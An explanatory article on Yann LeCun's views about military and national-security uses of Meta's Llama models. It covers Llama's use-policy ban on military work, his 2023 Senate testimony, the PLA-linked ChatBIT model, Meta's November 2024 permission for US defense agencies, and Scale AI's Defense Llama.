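# Yann LeCun on military and defense uses of AI and Llama

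## LeCun's role at Meta and the rules on using Llama

Yann LeCun is a French-American computer scientist who has worked on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI systems, since the 1980s. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He joined Meta (then Facebook) in 2013, founded its AI research laboratory and served as its chief AI scientist until late 2025, when he left to found his own company, AMI Labs. At Meta he argued publicly that companies should release their AI models for anyone to download, as Meta did with its Llama language models.

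In November 2024 Meta opened Llama to US defense and national security agencies. LeCun wants AI models to be freely available to all, but whether he also accepted their use by one country's armed forces needs checking. Llama itself was only partly available to all. Meta attached a list of forbidden uses to the download, and before that November the ban on military use applied to the Pentagon as much as to anyone else.

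### What LeCun did and did not decide

In a live interview in December 2024, *Meta's Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Makes the Case for Open Source*, the journalist Kara Swisher asked LeCun how he would get on with the incoming Trump administration after publicly attacking Donald Trump and Elon Musk. "I don't do policy at Meta," he answered. He said he worked on fundamental research and talked to many governments about AI technology, but had no influence on the relationship between Meta and the political system.

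Swisher had not asked about the Llama licence or the Pentagon at that point, so LeCun was not disavowing Meta's decision of the month before. But his remark does mean that nobody should read a Meta announcement on defense as LeCun's opinion, or his opinion as Meta policy. He told Swisher that he had an independent voice at Meta and did not do "corporate speech", and when he described a plan for training one shared model in data centers around the world, he said that this was his own view and not company policy. His statements in his own name are therefore decent evidence of what he thought, though he was a Meta executive when he made them.

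LeCun says that when Mark Zuckerberg asked him to set up the laboratory, he made three conditions: he would stay in New York, he would keep his professorship at New York University, and the laboratory would publish all its research and release its code. Zuckerberg agreed. By the time of the interview, the laboratory had about 500 people, and the Llama team was in a separate product-oriented organization called GenAI.

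LeCun was more involved in policy when Meta decided how to release Llama. In early 2023, Meta gave the first version only to people who asked permission and could show that they were researchers, because the legal position was uncertain and Meta did not know what people would do with the model. Companies then pressed Meta to open the next version. LeCun told Swisher that about 40 people, "from Mark Zuckerberg down", met for two hours every week for several months to debate safety, legal and many other issues. By his account, Zuckerberg then decided to release Llama 2, which came out in the summer of 2023. LeCun's use of "we" in telling this story suggests that he attended the meetings, but he does not say what he argued.

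### What came with the download

Meta and LeCun usually call Llama "open source", but LeCun gave Swisher a more careful explanation. With ordinary open source software, the user gets the source code and can change it and rebuild the program. An AI model has more parts, because a developer runs training code on collected data to produce a trained model, which consists of billions of numbers called weights. LeCun said Meta distributed the trained model and code for running and fine-tuning it (training it further on specialised data), but not the training data or most of the training code. This kind of release is usually called open weights.

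LeCun said that users with Llama's weights could fine-tune the model any way they wanted, without paying Meta or asking its permission. He added that there were "some limits", which he attributed to the legal landscape. He did not mention the limits that Meta itself had set.

Two documents set those limits. The license in force just before November 2024 was Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), dated 25 September. It grants a worldwide, royalty-free right to use, copy, modify and redistribute the model, provided the user follows a separate acceptable use policy. Under that policy, Meta's *Use Policy* for Llama 3.2, users agree not to help plan or develop activities that carry a risk of death or bodily harm. The military item in its list of examples begins "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage".

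The item already appeared in Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* and *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*. In both, it begins with the same words and also bars work on anything subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US export rules for weapons. Neither policy distinguishes between countries.

It is unclear how far the ban reached. The military item is an example under a heading about physical harm, so a lawyer could argue that the ban did not cover an army's payroll office because payroll puts nobody at risk. Meta explains a neighbouring item, on critical infrastructure, in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*. An electric company may not use Llama to manage a city's grid, even though running a grid is hardly harmful, but it may use Llama for unrelated work. If Meta read the military item in the same way, the ban would cover military applications but not an army's other work,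 such as payroll. This is an inference, since the FAQ contains no military example.

The FAQ also covers whether Llama is open source. Meta calls the terms a "bespoke commercial license" and does not call Llama open source. It also invites government agencies and their partners to request permission for uses the policy forbids, and promises to consider requests case by case. Meta could therefore keep the ban and still make exceptions for governments it chose.

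### A laboratory that breaks the policy

Suppose a military research laboratory downloads Llama 3.2 in October 2024. The staff copy the files to a machine with no internet connection, fine-tune the model on field reports and intelligence summaries, and give it to analysts.

Meta has a decent legal case. Anyone who uses Llama 3.2 accepts its licence, which includes the use policy. The laboratory is in breach once the analysts start work, and probably before, because the policy also covers planning and development. If the staff also trained the model to stop refusing certain requests, they would break the policy's rule against deliberately circumventing safety measures, which Meta had not included in the policies for Llama 2 and Llama 3.

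Meta may then terminate the agreement, and the laboratory must delete the model and stop using it. California law governs the contract, and only California courts can hear a dispute. This is a serious threat to an American contractor with assets and a reputation to lose, but it is hard to see what a California judgment would achieve against an army laboratory abroad, since the government that runs the laboratory would have to allow its enforcement.

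Enforcement also depends on Meta finding out about a breach. Once a user has downloaded the model, Meta "cannot access, view, or use your inputs or outputs" unless the user hands them over or publishes them. Meta would have to learn of the breach from a research paper, a journalist or an informer (the Llama 3 policy gives an email address for reports). It could then send a letter, but it could not switch off the model, delete the file, undo the fine-tuning or recall copies that the laboratory had already passed on.

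Developers train chat models on human ratings of their answers, partly so that the models refuse harmful requests. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) compares this training with the use policies and finds that the risks Meta targeted in Llama 2 closely match those its policy bans. The risks it quotes from Meta's technical report are crime and terrorism, hateful or self-harming content, and unqualified medical, financial or legal advice. They do not include ordinary military work, such as summarising intelligence. A model with this training might well help the analysts without being modified, and if it refused, the laboratory has the weights and could retrain it.

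LeCun told Swisher that Meta tested its models for harmful behavior before release and had given Llama 2 to hackers at the DEF CON security conference to probe. In almost two years of releases, he said, "we haven't been aware of anything really bad" that anyone had done with the models. That is some evidence that they had not been used for disinformation or mass fraud, because the victims would notice. It is much weaker evidence about the laboratory in the example, because Meta has no means of seeing its work. The scale of use also makes misuse harder to spot. LeCun cited 650 million downloads and 85,000 derived projects, and the second figure counts only projects that their makers had published.

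Now suppose the laboratory uses a closed model through an API, an interface that sends each request to the owner's servers and returns the answer. The weights never leave the owner's machines. The owner can record requests, block some of them, and end the laboratory's use of the model by closing its account. These controls don't rule out misuse, because determined users can hide behind a front company or split a suspicious task into innocent-looking pieces.

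Stability AI, which makes image models, applies one *Acceptable Use Policy* both to its API and to weights that customers run themselves. If the company learns of a violation, it "may suspend or terminate your access". This stops the service for an API customer, but a customer who has the weights on a disk loses only permission to use them.

People can use Llama through a hosting company or download it and run it themselves. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and many other companies run Llama on their own servers and rent it out, and they can cut a customer off. A laboratory that wanted to avoid this would download the model.

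### Why LeCun wanted open models anyway

LeCun saw the owner's power to refuse a user as the main danger, though it is a safeguard if one trusts the owner. At the start of a podcast interview, Fridman, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he called the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else". He was answering people who want to restrict access to AI systems for security reasons. He said this would leave a small number of companies in control of everything people read and learn.

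LeCun told Swisher that nearly all the information people see will come to them through AI assistants. If those assistants come from three companies on the West Coast of the United States, he argued, a few firms with one culture and one language will shape what the whole world reads, and democracy needs more diversity of opinion than that. He said governments outside the United States find this prospect "completely unacceptable". Open models, he argued, let people elsewhere fine-tune an assistant for their own language and values. His examples were Breton, which his great-grandfather's generation still spoke, and the hundreds of languages of India. He opposed regulating research and development because he thought it would make open models too risky for any company to distribute.

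LeCun's argument faces fair objections. Meta is itself a large company on the West Coast, and LeCun conceded that openness suits its business because it makes its money from advertising, while its rivals need to sell access to their models. The Llama licence also leaves Meta with some of the power he worried about. Under the Llama 3.2 terms, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out needs a separate licence, which Meta can refuse at its sole discretion. Bengio and others also object that open models give dangerous tools to people who want to build biological or chemical weapons. LeCun thought in December 2024 that such dangers had been wildly inflated.

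This argument is against private control over information, and armies hardly figure in it. An army that downloads Llama takes nothing away from other users, so the argument provides no grounds for objecting to military use, whether American or Chinese. It also provides no grounds for giving one country's forces a permission that others lack. LeCun would need a different argument to justify that, and he had made one about national security to the US Senate in 2023.

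He also did not oppose rules on what people do with AI. He told Swisher that he had no problem with regulating products, and that a ban on mass face recognition in public places was a good thing. A law against a particular military application would fit that position, but this is an inference, as he did not discuss such a law with her.

### After Llama

Meta released Llama 4, the last of the series, in April 2025 and kept the ban on military use in its use policy. LeCun left later that year, so the Muse models that followed are evidence only of Meta's policy, not of his views.

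The first of them, Muse Spark, was closed. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) presents it as a clean break from Llama, though Zuckerberg promised that open models would follow. One did in August 2026. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) announced a small model with 30 billion parameters, and Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) lists it under Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence with no list of forbidden uses. The military laboratory of the example could therefore fine-tune Muse Glimmer for its analysts without breaking a ban on military use. In Saini's *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (2026), Amanda Brock, who heads the open technology group OpenUK, called the new terms "markedly different from Llama" but noted that Meta had again held back the training data and code.

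Meta returned to its own license terms for its larger open model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), published on 15 October, puts the weights under a "Muse Model License" with limited commercial terms that let many developers use the model for free. Meta says it gave the model extra safety training because open weights carry their own considerations, but the announcement does not mention military use. The model has 816 billion parameters and runs on two desktop computers, so an offline laboratory would not need a data center to use it. Meta has kept its more advanced Muse Wonder to itself, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026).

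## The 2023 Senate testimony on open models and national security

On 19 September 2023, two months after Meta released Llama 2, LeCun made his national security case for open models to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The committee published the hearing record as *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The other two witnesses were Benjamin Jensen, who teaches at the Marine Corps University and works at CSIS, a Washington think tank, and Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies Chinese AI.

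*Testimony of Yann LeCun* (LeCun, 2023), the prepared statement, is partly a company document. Its points often begin with phrases like "At Meta, we believe", and LeCun's role at Meta was to advise on AI strategy, not to make policy. But when Senator Jon Ossoff asked him what he was proposing, LeCun described his answer as "what I'm arguing for personally and also Meta's policy", so the core of the argument is his own as well as Meta's.

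### How openness was meant to keep the US ahead

LeCun's first argument was that open models speed up research. If a company releases a trained model, outsiders, including many who could never afford to train one, can test it, find its weaknesses and build on it. He compared this to the internet, which runs largely on open source software, and expected an industry with one shared foundation to progress faster than dozens of companies each building their own.

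Open release alone favors no country, since a laboratory in Beijing can download the same weights as one in Boston. The national security case for it therefore depends on LeCun's claim, in his written statement, that open release lets Americans improve the models faster than others, "including potential adversaries", can obtain and build on them.

Drawing on Ding's argument, LeCun told the hearing that new ideas spread very quickly into local industry in the United States. He said that Silicon Valley exists because information flows so fast there, and that countries that are more isolated intellectually don't get the same effect. He concluded, "And so, it favors us to have open platforms."

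In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) makes an argument about whole economies. He separates a country's capacity to make breakthroughs from its capacity to spread them, and finds China much weaker at spreading them. He told the senators that China was far behind in adopting cloud computing and industrial software. By his count, 29 Chinese universities met a baseline standard for training AI engineers, compared with 159 American ones. These gaps are decent evidence about productivity over decades, but they matter less for an army, which may need only one competent team to put a downloaded model to work.

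LeCun concluded that if the United States and other democracies lead, the foundational models will be "developed here and represent and share our values". He did not explain how those values would persist once other developers downloaded and modified the models. Developers can fine-tune a model to follow a censor's rules just as they can fine-tune it to speak Breton. The claim is more plausible as one about defaults, because many developers will leave most of a model's behavior unchanged. Meta (2024) made a similar case the following March to the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department. The company wanted developers around the world to build on US technology, and said that American leadership in open source AI would benefit national security. It added that US government departments were already building tools on Llama 2.

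LeCun said that not every model can or should be open, and he told Ossoff that the law should neither require openness nor regulate it out of existence. He was talking about the basic technology, not the products that companies build on it. He gave no test for deciding which models should stay closed, and he did not mention an obvious candidate, usefulness to an enemy's army.

LeCun came closest to discussing government use when Senator Jerry Moran asked how agencies, particularly intelligence agencies, should combine off-the-shelf models with custom ones. He predicted that companies like Meta would produce common open platforms and that others would fine-tune them for particular applications, "whether it is in government, in education, in industry". He did not mention spying or war, but he also did not object to intelligence agencies using the models. He did not mention that Meta's policy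 for Llama 2 restricted its use for much of their work.

### Objections from the senators and from Ding

Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the hearing, made the main objection before LeCun spoke. He said that publishing model weights helps foreign governments as well as startups and hobbyists, and that those governments would use American releases for military and intelligence purposes. He later told LeCun that talk of "democratizing access" reminded him of the social media companies, which had promised to work out the guardrails afterwards.

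LeCun replied that the models released so far were basic infrastructure, and not particularly useful until someone customized them for an application. That is a weak answer to Warner's worry about foreign militaries, because an army can customize the models itself. But Warner had asked LeCun about guardrails in general, and had put the question about China's military to Ding.

Ding called it a tough debate. He agreed that openness helps to spread technology, especially basic layers such as the internet's protocols, but he was "less convinced" about specific, powerful models. For those he preferred API access, through which the government might also impose rules. He pointed out that Chinese developers could not use ChatGPT. LeCun had therefore relied on a researcher who did not share his conclusion. Ding did argue for running faster over a "Fortress America" that lets nothing out. China's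 slowness in spreading technology is a good reason not to panic when something leaks, but a much weaker reason to publish the weights of the most powerful models.

Senator Marco Rubio asked whether a country can risk limiting itself when its enemy does not. His example was a war against an "AI general" that decides faster than any human staff. LeCun also opposes limits on AI research, but Rubio's argument does little to support open release, because a government could lift every restriction on its own forces and still keep its models secret.

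A later remark by Rubio weakens LeCun's case more. He said a state does not need the best AI in the world for AI to influence its decisions. He imagined an authoritarian government starting a war because a flawed system, fed flattering data, had advised that the moment was right. If a second-rate model can do that much harm, being a generation ahead protects the United States less than LeCun's argument assumes.

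Ding defended international partnerships by pointing to satellites, where the United States relaxed its export controls after Chinese companies began buying parts from Europe. Senator James Lankford replied that satellites were a finished technology, but he worried that a partner in AI research would receive new work almost as soon as the Americans had it. When he asked about Meta's dealings with China, LeCun said that Meta did not operate there. Lankford then brought up the Chinese technology company Alibaba, and LeCun answered that it had installed Llama 2 and offered it through its cloud service outside China, "and so I don't know". Ding was asked what Meta should do about such partnerships.

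Llama's history also bore on the choice between open weights and an API. LeCun told Senator Martin Heinrich that users of the first version had been vetted, but did not mention that the model had leaked anyway. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal had written to Meta about the leak that June, in a letter that Hawley's office published in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*. They conceded that people had misused even the closed ChatGPT, but argued that a company can update and control a centralized model more effectively. The leak suggests that releasing weights only to a vetted group is an unstable compromise, since one careless recipient can make them public.

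### Surveillance, defense work and the "good guys"

Senator Ron Wyden asked LeCun who is responsible if AI informs a surveillance decision and the government spies on an American illegally. LeCun said this was well outside his expertise, as he was neither a lawyer nor a legislator. He then said that language models learn from publicly available data, not private user data, so there was no possibility of a privacy invasion "from that". But Wyden had asked about an agency's use of a model, which has little to do with the training data.

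Wyden tried again, asking how the accountability principles LeCun recommended for companies might apply to government. LeCun pointed to the voluntary commitments AI companies had made to the White House. When Wyden asked what in them answered his question, LeCun again said it was outside his expertise and offered to put him in touch with the right people. LeCun took no position on government surveillance in this exchange. Meta sent the committee written answers to follow-up questions in January 2024, but those are the company's answers and don't establish LeCun's own position.

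LeCun spoke much more freely about whether the technology was good enough for military work, and said language models were too unreliable: "You don't want to use them for defense applications because they can't plan." At best, he said, they could retrieve a plan from their training and adapt it. He expected systems capable of real planning to arrive over the next decade or so.

Jensen called this the first major disagreement among the witnesses. He thought good military planning depends heavily on retrieving knowledge and identifying the problem, and that even a basic language model could already help officers with both. LeCun's objection was technical and would no longer apply once the models improved. He did not say that armed forces should not use AI.

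Near the end of the hearing, LeCun repeated what he called an old joke, that things would be fine as long as the good guy with AI was better than the bad guy with AI. He had just said that platforms use AI to fight election interference, child abuse material, misinformation and deepfakes, but readers could easily mistake the remark for a view on arms races. He used the line again with Swisher in December 2024 while discussing hate speech and disinformation, saying the world needed "more powerful AI in the hands of the good guys" than in those of the bad guys. He said that AI was not good enough in 2017 for Facebook and Instagram to detect hate speech in every language, but that it had since become the best countermeasure.

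Neither remark is about armies, and the reasoning does not apply well to them. A platform can scan and delete posts on its own service, but a defense ministry has no such control over an enemy. LeCun also told the senators that good people with AI were more numerous, better educated and better resourced than bad ones. That is probably true when the opponents are spammers, but it is far from obvious when the opponent is the Chinese state.

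### DeepSeek and the American lead

The Chinese company DeepSeek had drawn on Llama in building its own models. In a July 2025 conversation with LeCun, transcribed in dig.watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), the journalist Nicholas Thompson said that this seemed to vindicate LeCun's belief in openness, but that many people in American national security had not wanted it to happen.

LeCun agreed that DeepSeek had learned from Llama, and added that Meta and the rest of the industry had since learned from DeepSeek and from Qwen, another Chinese family of models. He called China's habit of releasing its models "a good thing". He argued that closing Western research would be like shooting yourself in the foot, because the West's rivals would still get the ideas after a delay, while Western researchers would slow themselves down.

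Thompson thought LeCun was contradicting himself, because if he wanted the West to lead, surely it would be better if China could not study Llama. LeCun answered that China had excellent scientists and, even in complete isolation, would not be far behind and might be ahead in some respects. He also questioned whether Llama was American, saying that 12 of the 13 people who built the first version were in Paris, so "it's a French model". He said that what counts is how fast a country turns ideas into products, and that China was less efficient at this than Silicon Valley.

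This position is coherent but more modest than his 2023 testimony, in which he expected openness to keep the foundational models, and the values in them, American. By 2025 LeCun accepted that good models would come from anywhere and claimed a US advantage only in bringing them to market. If developers around the world build on DeepSeek or Qwen, the argument about values favors China. Developers may well be doing so already. LeCun told Swisher in 2024 that China had many excellent open models, and when Meta released Muse Spark Open in October 2026, it claimed only to have the most capable US open-weight model.

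The overall American lead has shrunk too. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, cites figures from Stanford's *AI Index* on the gap between the best US and Chinese models on the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes. The gap fell from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent in the 2026 edition. These figures include closed models, so they do not measure the effect of releasing Llama, but they do count against a confident prediction that the US would pull away. LeCun could reply that the gap would have narrowed even sooner without open research, though nobody can test that claim.

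Elbaum attributes much of the narrowing to distillation, in which a developer sends a large number of prompts to a powerful "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to imitate its answers. This needs only the teacher's outputs, so it also works on closed models. Elbaum's example is a 2023 Stanford project that produced a capable chat model for $600. The Stanford team fine-tuned Llama on answers from a closed OpenAI model, so Llama was the student, not the teacher as the article says. The project therefore needed both Llama's open weights and access to OpenAI's API.

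Distillation supports LeCun's case because a determined rival can use it to copy a closed model's abilities. It also weakens Ding's case for preferring APIs but does not defeat it, since the owner can watch for suspicious bulk queries and block them.

The remaining disagreement is about the value of a delay. LeCun thinks it would gain the West little and slow its own progress. Elbaum wants the Pentagon to have exclusive access to breakthrough models for a period before the public gets them, and to use the time to adapt them to military work. Even if a few months' head start mattered little to an economy, it might matter a good deal to an army that could use it. Jensen's testimony gives some reason to doubt that the Pentagon would use it with the speed LeCun admired in Silicon Valley. He told the senators that US agencies hoarded their data, that analysts lacked the training to explain why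 they disagreed with a model, and that bad bureaucracy could "kill great models".

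## November 2024: Llama in Chinese military research and US defense work

Senator Warner warned in 2023 that foreign governments would put American open models to military use. On 1 November 2024, Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters, in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) had done this with Llama. Three days later, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US agencies working on defense and national security.

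### ChatBIT

The six Chinese researchers called their system ChatBIT. Some of them worked at the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. The team fine-tuned a Llama model with 13 billion parameters on 100,000 military dialogue records to answer questions on military subjects. They wanted it to gather and process intelligence and to provide reliable information for operational decisions. They wrote that they would also explore strategic planning, simulation training and command decision-making. They did not say whether the PLA had put ChatBIT into service.

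It is not quite clear which version of Llama ChatBIT's makers used. Pomfret and Pang call it Llama 2 and date its release to February 2023, but the first Llama came out that month and Llama 2 followed in July. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, also connects ChatBIT to Llama 2, but cites Meta's February 2023 paper for it. So it was probably the first version, which Meta gave only to approved researchers before it leaked. If so, ChatBIT's makers needed either Meta's approval or a leaked copy, and the case illustrates the weakness of restricted release more than that of the open release LeCun defended in the Senate.

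Pomfret and Pang reported that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90 percent as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4. Cheung, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, gives details that make this result less impressive. ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B, another chatbot built on Llama, and the 90 percent figure was a claim others had made about Vicuna. The comparison used BLEU and ROUGE, which score an answer by the words and phrases it shares with a reference text. A model fine-tuned on military dialogue picks up military vocabulary, so it should score well even if its answers are not much more useful to an analyst.

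In one of the researchers' examples, ChatBIT accurately described the US Army Research Laboratory's work on AI, cybersecurity and drones when asked about the lab, while Vicuna got it wrong. That looks like a real improvement, but the researchers picked the examples, and Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do.

Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens (word fragments) that go into most models. Those trillions are needed to train a model from scratch. The Chinese researchers fine-tuned a model that Meta had already trained on about a trillion tokens, by Cheung's figure. Fine-tuning takes far less data because it builds on the existing model, and much of ChatBIT's ability therefore came from Llama.

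Researchers at AVIC, a Chinese state aircraft maker with ties to the PLA, also used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, while a second AI system made adjustments in real time. Cheung reports that this raised the system's score in a simulation by about 25 to 31 percent. Staff at an institute of the arms maker NORINCO explored using Llama 2 to control simulated troops in training exercises. Both uses appear in research papers, not in weapons in service, but they are closer to combat than ChatBIT, a chatbot that answers questions.

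In response, Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* (Meyer, 2024) quotes a separate company statement, which called it irrelevant that the researchers might have used one old version of Llama. Meta said that China was investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States, and that Chinese companies were releasing open models at least as fast as American ones.

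The age of ChatBIT's base model is a weaker argument than it looks. The model was old by November 2024, but a Chinese team starting work that month could have used Llama 3.2, which Meta had released for download in September.

Some members of Congress considered the matter relevant. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said it showed the need for the ENFORCE Act, an export control bill. According to Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*, the bill could effectively have stopped American developers from releasing open-weight models.

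### LeCun's answers on Chinese military use

LeCun's best-known comment, "They don't really need our open-source LLMs," comes from a statement praising Chinese AI research. He said Chinese scientists and engineers were very much on top of things, particularly in computer vision but also in language models.

*Meta, AI, and the US Military* (Arnold, 2024) takes the quotation from an Analytics India Magazine article about Meta's announcement. LeCun's original post has not been found, so its date and platform are unknown. The magazine also reported the news about ChatBIT, and LeCun may well have been responding to that news, but this is unconfirmed.

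LeCun was more direct with Swisher in December 2024, when she asked about possible misuse of open models and brought up the Chinese military chatbot. He called it minor and said its makers could have used one of "the many excellent open source Chinese models".

This is a reasonable argument about what Llama added. By November 2023, the Chinese company 01.AI had released Yi-34B, an open model larger than the Llama model behind ChatBIT. Cheung dates the ChatBIT paper to March 2024 and Reuters dates it to June, so a Chinese alternative existed before the paper came out, though perhaps not when the work began. Cheung also reports that Chinese researchers complained about how little Chinese-language data Llama was trained on, so a Chinese model might have suited them better.

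They used Llama anyway, as did the teams at AVIC and NORINCO, perhaps because the many tools and guides already written for it made it convenient. LeCun's argument shows only that the PLA would have lost little without Llama, not that it gained nothing from having it.

In a January 2025 post, reproduced in *Bluesky Thread* (2025), LeCun wrote that the Chinese developer DeepSeek "has profited from open research and open source", and gave Llama as an example. This is consistent with his earlier "don't really need" remark, since people can profit from something they don't need, but it makes that remark sound a little too dismissive.

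What a developer takes from Llama also matters. 01.AI's Yi-34B used the same architecture (the arrangement of the network's parts) as Llama 2, and some people took this as a sign that Chinese companies depended on Meta. EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, answered that all language models have very similar architectures and that 01.AI could have found any innovation in Llama 2 elsewhere. Models differ mainly in their training data, and 01.AI had put together its own. This supports LeCun on Chinese AI companies, but it doesn't help him much with ChatBIT, whose makers took Meta's trained weights and so also benefited from Meta's data and computing.

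Swisher then asked whether he thought what people did with the model was not Meta's responsibility. "No, it is to some extent, of course," he said, and described how Meta tested its models before release so that they would be "mostly safe".

The objection to ChatBIT is about who was asking and why, and testing before release gives Meta no control over that. Testers look for harmful outputs, and ChatBIT's question about the Army Research Laboratory would pass any such test, since a student could ask it for an essay. LeCun did not say what Meta should do if it is responsible "to some extent" for a foreign army's use of its weights. He evidently did not count ChatBIT among the "really bad" uses, since he said Meta knew of none.

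LeCun's reply was about whether the PLA's use of Llama mattered. He did not repeat Montgomery's point that the PLA had no permission to use it.

### The permission of 4 November

Meta had probably planned the permission before the Reuters report, though the report gave it another reason to present Llama as an American asset. Meyer thought the announcement was unlikely to be a response to the report, because Meta could hardly have assembled so many partners in a couple of days. Zuckerberg had also hinted at the move the week before the announcement, telling investors that Meta was working with the public sector "to adopt Llama across the US government", according to Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security*. Still, the announcement came so soon after the report that it looked like a response, and Xataka On's *China Is Using Meta's AI Technology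 for Military Purposes* presents it as one.

Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, made the announcement. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024) named 14 partner companies that would bring Llama to government. They included the defense contractors Lockheed Martin, Anduril and Palantir, consultancies such as Deloitte and Booz Allen, and cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft.

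Much of the work he described was ordinary. Oracle was using Llama to pull together aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster. Lockheed Martin was using it to write code and analyse data. IBM was bringing it to national security agencies' own data centers. But Scale AI, a defense contractor in which Meta had invested, was fine-tuning Llama for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". These uses are close to what the Chinese researchers wanted from ChatBIT, and Meyer noted that Meta was now letting American contractors do roughly what the Chinese researchers had done without permission.

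Clegg gave several reasons. He wrote that Meta, as an American company that owed its success partly to American values, wanted to contribute to the safety of the United States and its closest allies. He added that language models could help with logistics, tracking terrorist financing and cyber defense, and that open source software had supported the US military for decades. He also expected one open standard for AI to emerge worldwide, as Linux and Android had for other software, and argued that it should be American rather than Chinese.

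Clegg did not mention that Meta's policy banned military use. Meta kept the ban in its later policy for Llama 4, so the permission is best understood as an exception for chosen governments rather than a repeal. Xataka On, citing Bloomberg, reports that Meta gave the same permission to similar organizations in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which make up the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States.

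No public comment by LeCun on the permission has turned up, though he posts so often on social media that one may exist. When Swisher interviewed him in Washington the month after the announcement, she asked about Chinese military use of Llama but not American use. She mentioned Trump's nominee for defense secretary in a question about whether government should be more active, and LeCun responded by talking about chip supply and the need for AI trained on data from around the world.

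### Defense Llama

Scale AI's product, Defense Llama, was a version of Llama 3 that the company said it had trained on military doctrine, the laws of war and Pentagon policy. It was available only to government users. Scale AI promised "accurate, meaningful, and relevant responses".

The Intercept showed munitions experts the example on Defense Llama's website, in which a user asks which guided bombs an F-35B fighter could use to destroy a reinforced concrete building while minimizing collateral damage. Defense Llama recommends three, weighing from 500 to 2,000 pounds. The experts thought the answer was useless. Trevor Ball, a former US Army bomb disposal technician, found factual errors in it, including a type of 500-pound bomb that the United States doesn't have. He added that nobody could give sensible advice knowing only that the building was made of concrete.

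Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, said that no American targeting team was using such a model to choose weapons, and that anyone who suggested it would be "laughed out of the room". N.R. Jenzen-Jones, director of the consultancy Armament Research Services, was more worried about analysts without munitions training, who would be less likely to spot the errors. The answer was also based on the user's probably false assumption that the strike needed this kind of bomb.

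Scale AI replied that the image was a hypothetical example and that it was "ridiculous" to treat it as the output of a deployed model. The company later captioned the image "for demo purposes only". The reply is partly fair, because The Intercept examined an advertisement and did not test the product. But Scale AI had chosen the example to show what Defense Llama was good at, and had used the same airstrike scenario in a private demonstration for the trade publication DefenseScoop. Scale AI did not answer when The Intercept asked whether Pentagon customers were using the tool this way. Meta declined to comment.

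LeCun had told the Senate a year earlier that language models were unfit for defense work because they can't plan. He still held this view in December 2024, when he told Swisher that the agentic systems of the time, which carry out tasks in several steps, didn't really plan but "kind of cheat" by learning templates of plans. He was not talking about Defense Llama, but Scale AI was selling that language model for planning military operations, and on LeCun's view it could not have done that job well. His objection hardly applies to Oracle's work with maintenance documents, where the model only has to find and summarise text and a technician can check the result.

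### Objections to the permission

Whoever uses a model is partly responsible for dealing with its unreliability, as Clegg argued. He wrote that countries using AI for national security are responsible for doing so ethically and in line with international law, and pointed to a political declaration on military AI that the United States and many allies had endorsed. His position leaves Meta little responsibility. LeCun's "to some extent" seems to leave it more, although he was talking about China.

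Another objection is that Meta took sides by deciding which armies could use a model it had described as open to the world. Clegg openly wanted Llama to serve the strategic interests of the United States and its closest allies. A practical argument for the exception, which he did not make, is that Meta could enforce its ban on military use much more easily against an American contractor than against a Chinese army laboratory. Before November 2024, the ban therefore restrained the American military more than the Chinese one, and the exception partly corrected this.

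But it fits badly with LeCun's worry about the world's dependence on a few West Coast companies. India's army, for example, was not among those Bloomberg listed, so it would have had to ask a company in California for an exception.

LeCun's closest later remark came in June 2026, after he had left Meta, when he criticised an American ban on distributing Anthropic's most advanced models as a tool of power. TechCentral.ie quotes him as saying, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." He was not discussing military use. He could consistently oppose keeping a model from civilians and accept that an army may use it, so the remark doesn't show what he thought of Meta's permission.

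A harder problem for Meta is whether the outside developers who improved Llama consented to its military use. Clegg credited open source AI's success to "the contributions of thousands of developers around the world", and LeCun told Swisher that outsiders had come up with innovations that Meta would not have thought of or had time for. Some of those people may not want to help any army. A developer who improved Llama in 2023 could read a policy that ruled out warfare and espionage, and had no say when Meta made an exception. Linux contributors also have no say over who runs their software, and armies do run it, but Linux comes with no ban on military use, so they know what they are agreeing to.

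The people who supply training data are in a similar position. LeCun wanted libraries and cultural institutions to provide texts so that future models could speak languages like Breton, but he recognised that they might not want to give the material to big American companies. They might be even more reluctant if Lockheed Martin could use the resulting model. LeCun preferred a shared global model that no single company would own, which would at least stop one company from deciding which armies could use it. Neither he nor Clegg addressed consent to military use.

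### Whether Llama made a difference to either army

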